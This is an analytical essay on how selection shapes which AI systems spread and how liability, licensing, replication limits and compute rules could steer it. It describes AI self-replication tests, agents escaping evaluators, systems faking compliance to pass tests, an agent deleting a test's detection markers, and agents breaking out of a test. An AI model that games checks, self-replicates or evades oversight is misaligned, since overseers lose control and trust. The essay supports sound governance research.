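# Liability, licensing and limits on replication as ways to shape which AI systems spread

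## How AI systems are copied and what decides which ones spread

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, plus the code that runs them. Whoever holds the file can copy it exactly, run a thousand copies at once, change a copy by training it further, or delete them all. Each running copy is an *instance*. A few models end up with a great many instances and become the starting point for later models, while most get little use and disappear. Buyers, laws, running costs, chip supply and the quality of rival products all help determine which models spread. Together, these factors make up the *selection environment*.

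Governments influence which AI systems spread, whether or not they mean to. If a court makes a company pay for damage done by its AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser), running agents of that kind becomes more expensive. An export rule that keeps advanced chips out of a country reduces the number of instances anyone there can run. Both measures change which systems people copy, without altering any system's weights. Since developers build new systems largely out of old ones, both also change what later systems are like.

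### Selection without any wish to reproduce

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ from one another, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of them requires genes or a desire to reproduce. Hendrycks applied these conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes this in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), arguing that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Hendrycks and Boudry agree that AI systems undergo some form of selection.

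Hendrycks's magazine article *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* gives the everyday example of algorithms that recommend videos. Companies keep and refine the ones that hold users' attention and discontinue the rest, so the surviving algorithms become more addictive, without any algorithm having to want this. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the finance scholars Lo and Zhao (2026) likewise assume that AI systems whose behaviour leads to more copying become more common over the generations, whether or not they intend to reproduce.

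Even a model trained from scratch can meet the second condition, resemblance, because it inherits a good deal if its developer reuses an older architecture, dataset or training environment. Hendrycks also counts imitation of an earlier system as inheritance. A *lineage* is a group of AI systems linked by this kind of descent, through copying, further training or distillation.

The most detailed records of such descent come from Hugging Face, the main site where people publish and download models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models there. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. In 85% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, the child kept its parent's licence. The number of descendants varied widely. One IBM model had 146, but only two of its eighteen direct children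 had any.

They also found that two models tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would not produce this, so the changes must run in a common direction. One such change is that licences restricting use tend to give way to permissive ones further down the tree, even where this may breach the original terms. That should worry anyone who writes rules, because a restriction that travels with a model as text is itself an inherited trait, and copying can lose it. The comparison covered only labels and descriptions, so it reveals little about whether a behaviour such as deception passes from parent to child.

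As for the third condition, users' switch from Meta's Llama models to Alibaba's Qwen shows how fast differences in copying can add up. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted the new models that people built on each family. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. They note that a small lead in performance can create a large one in adoption, because users by default take the best open model available.

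Copying and inherited variation do not guarantee observable selection. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model that copies itself and passes on its variations. The original model copied itself too well for any improvement to show, so the experimenters had to build a deliberately poor copier before they could study selection.

### Five routes of copying

*Replication* means any process that produces more instances or successors of a system, whether people or the system itself starts it. These processes differ in who decides to start them and who pays for them.

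The simplest way to copy an AI system is to run more instances of an existing model. The developer, who builds the model, or the deployer, who uses it in a product or task, decides whether to do this. The main costs are chip time and electricity, which end when the instance stops. Cadotte (2026) states in *Evolutionary AI Control* that organisations deploy more agents when they expect each one to contribute more than it costs. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they reached a solution in about 88 hours. Instances of one model share the same weights, so adding more does not change their traits. Different model lineages compete for the chips needed to run their instances.

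A developer can also train a successor. At the frontier, few firms can afford the training run, staff and experiments this requires. Engineers usually choose what to keep from the old model, but they can let a score determine part of that choice. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, agents rewrite their own code, and test results help determine which versions are used to produce new ones.

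That makes AI systems evolve faster than organisms. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models three ways for a lineage to adjust after its environment changes: selection among fixed variants, selection plus learned improvements that successors inherit, and agents that generate and test variants of themselves. When learning works well enough, each method is faster than the one before it. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best variant starts out rare. But if a test measures the wrong thing, extra search leads the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner.

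Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a larger one. Developers often distill their own models to get a cheaper product, but a rival with enough access to the outputs can do the same. The queries and a modest training run typically cost far less than the original model did. Distillation transfers behaviour without copying the weights, so a rule that protects only the weight file does not cover it.

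Once a developer releases a model with open weights, which anyone can download, each user decides whether to copy it. The file is usually free, and the user pays for hardware. Lambert and Brand tracked 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of open language models by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. About three quarters were of models with fewer than ten billion weights, which run on modest machines. Downloads are only a rough measure of replication, because automated software tests inflate the count and a single download can be used to run any number of instances.

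The last route is *self-replication*, in which a system copies itself without a person deciding on it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents told to do so set up working copies of themselves in tests, and that one or two data-centre GPUs (the chips that run most AI) were enough to run a copy. Whoever owns the machine pays for running it. The tests did not establish whether a system would try this unprompted. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that such copying opens the way to evolution outside human control, though they do not call the copying itself a product of evolution.

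The number of people a regulator has to deal with also varies by route. A handful of firms train frontier successors, many more can distil models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run open weights. When an agent makes a copy on its own, there may be no person who decided to make it.

### The growth factor

The *growth factor* of a type of system is the number of its instances in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and say it lasts three months to a year.

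In this example, two types of AI system start with 1,000 instances each. Type A grows by 10% per generation (a growth factor of 1.10) and type B by 5% (1.05). After *t* generations, A has 1,000 × 1.10^*t* instances and B has 1,000 × 1.05^*t*.

| Generation | Instances of A | Instances of B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 2,594 | 1,629 | 61% | 39% |
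| 25 | 10,835 | 3,386 | 76% | 24% |
| 50 | 117,391 | 11,467 | 91% | 9% |

B grows more than elevenfold but still ends up as a small minority. The shares depend only on the ratio of the two growth factors, 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048 per generation, so anything that raises both by the same proportion does not change the shares. A result in Lo and Zhao depends on this. If a system's helpfulness makes people richer and they spend the gains on all AI lineages alike, the helpful lineage gets no advantage from it and still bears the cost.

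Fifty generations would take between twelve and fifty years by their estimate, and a type that starts rare needs longer. If A began with 1% of all instances, it would take about 99 generations just to catch up.

A type that grows unevenly spreads more slowly than one that grows steadily at the same average factor. Suppose a third type alternates between a good generation with a growth factor of 1.5 and a bad one with 0.7. Its average factor is 1.10, the same as A's. But growth multiplies, so over two generations it grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, or about 2.5% per generation, which is slower than B. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can hit all of them at once, and protection against bad generations can be worth slower growth in good ones.

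### Acting on goals and acting on copying

Most safety work targets a system's goals or behavior. For example, a rule might require developers to train models to be honest, or to test that they refuse dangerous requests. A rule on copying instead changes how many instances or successors a system gets, without changing the system itself.

The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes under selection, keeps the two apart:

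Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between a system and its successors. Rules on copying work mainly through the first term, which is large when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Rules on goals work mainly through the second term, which is large when successors differ from their parents, as they do after retraining.

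If type A breaks a safety rule in 2% of its tasks and type B in 1%, the average starts at 1.5%. After fifty generations it is about 1.9%, even though no system has changed and tests of individual systems give the same results as at the start. Cadotte proves more generally that selection can push a population past a certified limit while each agent's own rate stays fixed.

Another of Cadotte's counterexamples concerns a coding agent that may copy itself to share out its work. A small fraction of the copies start up outside the permitted environment. Monitors remove these strays fast enough that each leaves less than one successor on average, but their number can still grow because nobody has limited the permitted population that produces them. For example, if a permitted population of 1,000 grows by 10% per generation, new strays equal to 1% of that population appear each generation, and each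 stray leaves half a successor on average, there are nearly 2,000 strays after fifty generations, and their number rises in step with the permitted population.

Cadotte therefore wants developers to decide, before they deploy a model, who has permission to copy it, which traits pass to its successors, and how much computing power or other resources each new copy may obtain. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's strictest proposal, as reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that people must keep absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

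Control over copying cannot replace work on AI systems' goals. Agents that copy themselves only as permitted can still do harm through their actions, which is why Cadotte separates reproductive success from human interests. Somebody also has to judge which systems should get fewer copies, which requires testing their behaviour. In a model by Lo and Zhao, penalties that are too harsh can favour systems that only look compliant.

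### Four kinds of rule

Liability makes someone pay when an AI agent causes harm. If the developer or deployer expects to pay for the damage, each copy of a harmful type of agent earns them less, so they run fewer copies.

Licensing forbids an activity, such as deploying a certain class of system, until an authority approves it. Few or no instances of an unapproved system can run lawfully, however profitable the system would be.

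Limits on self-copying and on acquiring resources restrict how an agent may multiply or sustain itself. Rana and Singh suggest, for example, that agents should not obtain cloud servers on their own or deploy themselves without supervision.

Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI. Rules on access to compute set who can get it and on what terms. Every instance needs some compute, so these rules can affect all five routes of copying, though they have much less effect on small models that run on ordinary hardware.

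## Judging whether people or open competition decide what is copied

Before choosing a rule on copying AI systems, a regulator needs to know whether people decide which systems multiply or whether competition determines this regardless of what people prefer. If a company chooses which systems to run and which to delete, a fine or a licence condition can change its choice. If an agent rents servers and starts copies by itself, there may be nobody for a fine to deter, and the rule has to target the servers, the payments or the original release of the agent.

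### The case that competition decides

Hendrycks argues that competition may weaken developers' safety measures so much that natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, because even if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build agents that outcompete the altruistic ones. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, which often includes an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless.

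This happens through ordinary business decisions. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The agents behave alike most of the time, but the rival's occasionally have a profitable option that the law-abiding ones lack, so they do better and more companies copy them. Human checks disappear in a similar way. If an advertising agent needs no correction for a year, its owner stops checking its work, and later gives it open-ended goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Agents also last longer when they are awkward to switch off.

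Armed forces face the same pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but are certain to lose the war if the enemy gives its AI more authority and they do not. They may accept the risk, although nobody on either side wants the result.

The historical evidence is a trend away from AI whose rules engineers could inspect, such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep learning systems, which learn from data, replaced such programs because they perform better, although even their makers understand them poorly. This shows developers giving up a safety property for performance, but it shows selection for selfishness only if the word is defined very broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, does define it that broadly. Under its definition, an AI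 that helps people build smarter but less interpretable AI has behaved selfishly, because human control shrinks. Much ordinary progress in AI would then count as selfish, which makes the claim easier to establish and less alarming.

Hendrycks doubts that people could simply breed the bad traits out of AI systems. The people nominally in charge mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". An agent that recognises a test can also behave well until the test is over, just as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions only under inspection. And once a society depends on an agent, it may be too late to select against it.

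Hendrycks's own remedies work at several levels:

- **Objectives.** An agent could consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true.
- **Internal controls.** An "artificial conscience", a separate module, could block immoral actions, and other software could inspect a network for deception.
- **Institutions.** Cooperating agents could form a "Leviathan" that restrains any agent trying to seize power. This fails if one agent is stronger than all the others together, or if the group colludes against people. Governments could also approve AI systems before use, as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft, and sign treaties.

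Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems persist. He urges companies and nations to cooperate closely enough to eliminate competitive pressure. Most of these remedies change how agents behave, but requiring approval before use, refusing rights and reducing competition affect what is copied.

### The domestication reply

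In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces" scheme, which rates evolving populations along several dimensions instead of classifying each as Darwinian or not. In the clearest Darwinian cases, variations are small, offspring inherit from very few parents, and success depends on an individual's own features. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply at different rates but have no source of variation.

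AI development is far from the clearest cases of natural selection. Engineers make large changes at once, and they borrow from rivals, which mixes lines of descent. Most important, people with some foresight choose which variants survive.

Boudry and Friederich then accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's minimal meaning is enough to show that selection applies to AI, but the evidence that selection breeds selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild. Dog breeding also satisfies the minimal meaning, and it has produced meek and obedient animals, because people kill dogs that attack humans or stop those dogs from breeding.

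Biologists usually test for domestication by asking who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates, and an animal that escapes and breeds freely is feral. AI is domesticated by this test because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from GPT-4 making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

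A domesticated system, meaning one whose copying people control, can still be dangerous. An army that selects the most lethal weapon system fully controls which systems are copied, just as breeders of fighting dogs controlled which dogs bred. Evidence that people control copying therefore shows only whose wishes the systems will come to reflect.

In a market, those wishes are largely the buyers'. Boudry and Friederich point out that cars, aircraft and nuclear power became safer while firms competed. Airlines publicise their safety records, and the legal settlements after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But Boudry and Friederich say this progress depends on strict regulation, liability laws and consumers who want safety. Because regulation and liability laws helped make aviation safer, its history is a poor reason to do without them. Airline passengers also have a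 direct interest in safety because a crash can kill them, whereas many AI products may harm people other than their buyers, who then have much less reason to choose a safer product.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, because it can fail in far more ways and its makers understand it less well. But they argue that poor understanding does not make selection blind. For millennia, breeders selected for the traits they wanted without knowing about genes, although some experiments went wrong, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

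They call the worry about deception circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, and natural selection was supposed to explain that selfishness. This is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but it should not reassure a regulator much, because selection acts on a trait whatever its origin. If training accidentally produces deceptive models, and tests reject the clumsy ones but pass the skilful ones, skilful deception becomes more common.

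The deeper disagreement is over what counts as control. Suppose that three firms could each refuse to deploy a risky agent, but that any firm refusing alone would lose its customers to the other two. Boudry and Friederich would say that people decide what is copied in this case, while Hendrycks would say that competition does. Someone writing rules needs to know whether a refusal changes the number of copies. If one firm refuses, the same number of copies run at the other two, whereas a rule that binds all three reduces the number. In such a market, people therefore control copying only as far as they can act together.

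Boudry and Friederich agree with the other camp that AI systems could become selfish and dominant if they reproduced and competed without supervision. They add that very capable systems might deliberately design their own successors. They do not class that as blind selection, but people would not be deciding what to copy either.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen had a different complaint about Hendrycks's paper. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), he objected that it relied on a series of verbal arguments, though biology and economics have plenty of models for the subject. He asked for a model that included two things. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few employers look for ruthless assistants. The second is that people can use principal–agent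 contracts, which tie an agent's reward to results when the employer cannot watch all the work. If AIs shirked altogether under such contracts, people might stop investing in them.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models part of the problem. In the model, profit-maximising firms use AI to automate production, including the production and promotion of AI itself. A machine that steers production towards making more machines can then displace one that serves production efficiently.

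The result depends on whether AI systems are perfectly transparent. If they are not, self-promoting machines destabilise every efficient arrangement, and the only stable competitive outcome reduces consumption to catastrophic levels. Cowen posted the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and welcomed it with the words "we finally have a model of some of these claims".

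This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows that the domestication test is incomplete. The firms in the model pursue their own profits, and the outcome is still terrible. Someone applying the test therefore has to ask both who controls copying and whether those people can see the traits they are selecting.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They use the term for AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish two settings. In a *breeder scenario*, people choose the criteria of success and decide which systems are copied. In an *ecosystem scenario*, systems spread by their own success in an open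 environment, without human choice.

Tierra, an early example of ecosystem evolution, is a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races. Tierra ran safely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that some current techniques are moving towards letting open competition decide what is copied, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry disagrees because human designers chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents are copied. Boudry seems right, since people chose how the agents are scored and can stop the run, even though nobody reviews each copy.

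The three also criticized the comparison with farm animals. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which do not affect who is in control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, the advantage that lets people keep control. Boudry replies that chess programs now far surpass the best human players without having become harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the example is weak evidence about agents that can write code and open accounts.

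Another objection was that the domestication argument rests on an assumption of central control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of users select among its variants. The developer may have bred for docility, while a platform rewards engagement and a criminal wants offensive capability. Boudry still counts all of them as breeders. Many farmers and dog owners also chose separately, and their different tastes produced different breeds. Such variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all converge on one selfish type. On this view, any harm comes from human aims, as with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

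Laufer and colleagues found that models tuned from one parent drifted in a common direction, which gives some reason to doubt that diverse tastes cancel out. But that drift was in labels and descriptions, which is very different from a shared drift towards selfishness.

The paper proposed complete, centralised human control of AI reproduction, partly because AI could evolve quickly. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated species, since a language model might work out which function it lacks and then find the code for it elsewhere.

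Boudry's commentary in *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral*, accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but said the paper overstated how near it is. In their reply, Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, arguing that when expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, regulators should plan for the worst outcome within that range. They also warned that a breeder scenario can turn into an ecosystem scenario, because a system that can both deceive and act gains leverage over people, which could help it become able to replicate with inherited variation. They cited the self-copying tests by Air and colleagues, among others.

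Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the precautionary principle counts the harms of a technology and ignores the harm of going without it. Several governments suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine because of blood clots, although Covid caused far more of them. But Boudry notes that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, allows a narrower version for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

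Precaution justifies some rules better than others. A ban on releasing agents that replicate without supervision would probably prevent little useful activity, because people who want more copies can start them themselves. Complete central control of copying would prevent much more. Taken literally, it would rule out publishing model weights, since anyone can copy a published file.

Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI "phenotypically", by its outward behaviour, and that this makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders have always worked this way.

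A simple calculation supports Müller and colleagues here. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent task, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is three million tests. A service that handles ten million tasks a day could pass and still fail about ten times daily. A developer who overlooks a rare defect has put it into every instance, whereas a dog breeder who did so would have only a few bad dogs. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which a deceptive system would not do.

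Boudry argues that current language models only appear to deceive. In biology, deception spreads by leaving more copies of the deceiver's genes, but a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This is too strong, because if a developer picks the parent of the next model partly by user ratings, a model that fools its users can leave more descendants. Boudry's better argument is that laboratories retrain models when they catch them deceiving, so deception leads to fewer copies of a model, but this applies only to the deception they catch.

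Readers of Boudry's rejoinder objected that OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face in July 2026. An August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident counts against the view that AI systems simply wait for instructions. It is much weaker evidence of an ecosystem scenario, which would require inherited differences between agents to affect how many copies each one left.

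The two sides agree on a good deal. "Feral" and "ecosystem" are different words for the same danger, and both sides want to keep AI out of it. Boudry endorses the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild. Boudry also thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape, through accident or malice, and expects a long arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. The two sides still disagree about how close the danger is and how much control beyond a ban it justifies. Unlike both sides, Hendrycks holds that market competition already amounts to Darwinian selection.

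### Thresholds of evolvability

Rana and Singh wrote to the same journal that the breeder–ecosystem distinction will be hard to govern until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for a working evolutionary loop in the whole system around a model, including its tools and memory. It has five parts:

- **Replication.** Can the system create new instances on its own?
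- **Inheritance.** Do prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) persist from one version to the next?
- **Variation.** Can versions come to differ through rewriting, further training, merging or new tools?
- **Selection.** Do rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales, survival or evasion favour some versions?
- **Access.** Can the system reach browsers, cloud servers, robots or an institution's workflows?

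To show why this is urgent, they cite Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent refine its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. An assessor who tested only the underlying model would miss those changes.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of all these components and to release agents only under certain conditions. Besides the bans on obtaining cloud servers autonomously and on unsupervised self-deployment, they ask for signed and revocable variants, sandboxed execution, independent logs of high-risk actions, and shutdown tests set in advance.

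The release conditions are concrete enough to audit. The five properties are harder to audit because the letter gives no cut-off for any of them, and most commercial AI systems would show some inheritance, variation and selection. The letter also gives no method of combining the properties. An assessor could use Lewontin's conditions to do this, first checking for inheritance, variation and selection together, since evolution needs all three, and then using the answers on replication and access to judge whether it can continue without people. The assessor should also ask who, if anyone, can stop the copying.

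### A chatbot, a downloadable model and a self-funding agent

Applied to three typical systems, the criteria give quite different results.

| Criterion | Hosted chatbot | Downloadable model | Agent that pays for its own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts copies | The provider | Anyone with suitable hardware | The agent |
| What successors inherit | Weights, data and prompts the provider keeps | Weights, adapters and merges that users share | Code, prompts and memory the agent transfers |
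| Where variation comes from | The provider's changes | Changes by many separate users | The agent's own changes, if it can make them |
| What selection favours | Sales, ratings and passing the provider's tests | Whatever each user wants | Income above server costs, and staying online |
| Access to the outside | Tools the provider enables | Tools each user connects | Payments, servers and the internet |
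| Who can stop the copying | The provider | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Server and payment companies, if they can identify it |

The hosted chatbot is in a breeder scenario. One provider holds the weights and can withdraw a version everywhere, so a licence or a damages award applies to the party that decides which versions are copied. The main danger is that a provider that promotes whichever version users rate highest may select for flattery, since, as Hendrycks notes, a product can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. A regulator should look at the provider's criteria for choosing successors, and should repeat the assessment if the provider lets the chatbot rewrite its own tools or start further agents.

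Many people choose which variants of a downloadable model to copy, and no one coordinates their choices. Boudry is right that this does not meet the definition of an ecosystem scenario, because people still choose each copy. But no one can reverse the release. Revocable signatures would help only where a hosting company or an app store checks them, because a user can run an unsigned copy on a private machine. The developer's decision to publish is the last point at which a rule can affect every copy. After that, rules have to deal separately with the businesses that host or sell the variants, and lineage records will be most complete for the users who need the least oversight.

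The agent that pays for its own servers fails Rana and Singh's release conditions even if its abilities are modest. Suppose that each instance earns $550 a month and its server costs $500. The surplus from ten instances is then enough to rent an eleventh server, which gives a growth factor of 1.10 a month, and a thousand instances become nearly ten thousand in two years. If they are exact copies, the problem is one of control but not yet of evolution, as with most computer viruses. If the agent can also alter its code and pass the changes on, versions with a larger surplus spread faster, whether the surplus comes from better work or from cheating customers or dodging bills.

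Whether people decide what is copied depends largely on which decisions the owner still makes. If a person approves every new server, the agent is back in a breeder scenario, because someone can refuse. If the owner has instead given a standing instruction to rent another server whenever the balance allows, nobody decides on the copies that follow. An assessor should therefore check who holds the payment credentials and whether each purchase needs a human signature, and should treat a general authorisation as self-replication even when the account is in the owner's name.

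## Setting the strength of a restriction so that it does not reward evasion

Where people decide which AI systems multiply, they also have to decide how severely to restrict one that behaves badly. Lo and Zhao model this choice in their work on the coevolution of humans and AI. In their model, a harsh restriction can do worse than a moderate one, because it can make faking good behaviour more advantageous than behaving well.

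They measure a restriction's strength by the *replication penalty*, the fraction of its copies a system loses when an evaluator judges that it behaves badly. With a penalty of 0.3, a system that would have had 100 copies in the next generation has 70, and a penalty of 1 is a ban. A regulator could impose this loss by limiting deployment, withholding compute or refusing further training.

### Four responses to a penalty

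The model contains four types of system:

- A *self-directed* system spends everything it earns on getting itself copied, and bears the penalty when it comes.
- A *compliant* system gives up a fraction *c* of its resources to do what people want.
- A *display* system behaves like the self-directed one but spends a fraction *d* on passing the evaluation.
- An *escape* system spends a fraction *x* on running where the evaluator has no power over it, for instance on servers that nobody inspects.

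No type has to plan anything, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test can produce a display system by accident. Lo and Zhao recount a similar case among the self-rewriting agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one descendant earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it.

The evaluator mistakenly penalises a fraction *e* of compliant systems and fails to penalise the same fraction of self-directed systems. Some error is hard to avoid even for an honest and careful tester. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that each test uses only a sample of a model's behaviour, so a model that fails on one sample may pass on another.

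With *p* for the penalty, the growth factors are as follows, relative to a self-directed system that nobody penalises:

| Type | Relative growth factor |
|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − *e*)*p* |
| Compliant | (1 − *c*)(1 − *ep*) |
| Display | 1 − *d* |
| Escape | 1 − *x* |

A type with a relative factor below 1 can still grow. If an unpenalised system grows by 50% per generation, a type with a factor of 0.85 grows by 27.5%. Which type predominates in the long run depends only on how the factors rank.

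### The lower and upper limits

Compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones when (1 − *c*)(1 − *ep*) is greater than 1 − (1 − *e*)*p*. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 − 2*e* + *ce*) > *c*, so the penalty must satisfy

*p* > *c* / (1 − 2*e* + *ce*).

If the evaluator never errs, this condition becomes *p* > *c*, meaning that the penalty must exceed the burden of compliance. Errors raise the minimum penalty needed. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *law, public enforcement of* that the same thing happens in ordinary law enforcement. Deterrence depends on the difference between the fine people can expect if they offend and the fine they can expect if they do not. Both kinds of error shrink this difference, because wrongful acquittals lower the first fine and wrongful convictions raise the second.

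For compliance to beat display, (1 − *c*)(1 − *ep*) must exceed 1 − *d*. The condition for escape is the same with *x* in place of *d*. Both hold when

*p* < (min(*d*, *x*) − *c*) / (*e*(1 − *c*)).

This upper limit exists only because the evaluator sometimes misjudges compliant systems. Those systems then incur the penalty, while display and escape systems never do, so each increase in the penalty puts compliant systems at a slightly greater disadvantage. With a perfect evaluator there is no upper limit, provided that faking and escaping are both more burdensome than compliance.

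In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance costs 0.10, the error rate is 0.10, display costs 0.15 and escape costs 0.20. Compliance then wins only for penalties between about 0.123 and 0.556. They give the growth factors at three penalties:

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
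| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Winner | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

At a penalty of 0.9, openly self-directed systems almost disappear, but the display systems that replace them behave just as badly and pass the test. A falling failure rate is therefore poor evidence that a harsh rule works, unless someone also checks behaviour with a method that the systems have not been selected to pass.

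### How far the range moves

Lo and Zhao give only that one set of costs. The figures below are calculated from their formulas, changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Compliance wins above | and below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.556 |
| Error rate 0.05 | 0.110 | No upper limit |
| Error rate 0.20 | 0.161 | 0.278 |
| Error rate 0.25 | 0.190 | 0.222 |
| Compliance costs 0.05 | 0.062 | No upper limit |
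| Display costs 0.12 | 0.123 | 0.222 |
| Display costs 0.10 or less | Never | Never |

An evaluator's errors narrow, from both ends, the range of penalties that favour compliance. With these costs, no penalty favours compliance once the error rate reaches about 0.27. Even a very accurate evaluator doesn't help when faking compliance costs no more than complying. Halving the cost of compliance removes the range's upper limit, so a regulator may do more good by publishing free compliance tools than by doubling the fines.

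Within the range, a lower penalty is often better than one in the middle. The compliant systems' lead over their nearest rival is greatest where self-directed and display systems grow equally fast. In the original example, this happens at a penalty of about 0.167, where the lead is 4.1% per generation, compared with 2.3% in the middle of the range. But a regulator who is unsure of the four numbers might aim higher, because this penalty is uncomfortably close to the lower limit.

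Even a well-chosen penalty works slowly against fakes. With a penalty of 0.3, a compliant lineage that starts out as common as a self-directed one is ten times as common after 13 generations, but it needs about 86 generations to gain the same lead over a display lineage. If a generation lasts between three months and a year, 86 generations take at least two decades.

The formulas treat both kinds of mistake alike, but the two affect the limits differently. Suppose the evaluator wrongly penalises 5% of compliant systems and passes 15% of self-directed ones. The lower limit hardly changes, at 0.124, and there is no upper limit. If the two rates are swapped, the upper limit falls to 0.370. An authority that intends to punish severely should therefore first make sure that it rarely penalises compliant systems, for example by retesting every system that fails.

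It can also look for the fakes directly. In the original example, the upper limit would disappear if a separate check removed 5% of display instances in each generation and no compliant ones. That is a modest catch rate, but it is hard to design a check that display systems have not already learned to pass.

All this counts against a well-known argument for high fines, which Polinsky and Shavell attribute to the economist Gary Becker. The argument is that a state can save money by raising the fine to the maximum and inspecting less often, since the expected fine stays the same. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest possible fine need not be best when offenders can spend money on avoiding detection. Malik was concerned with the cost of avoidance, but in Lo and Zhao's model the avoiders also multiply. Saving money on tests is then doubly harmful,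 because cheaper tests usually make more errors, which narrows the range of penalties that work.

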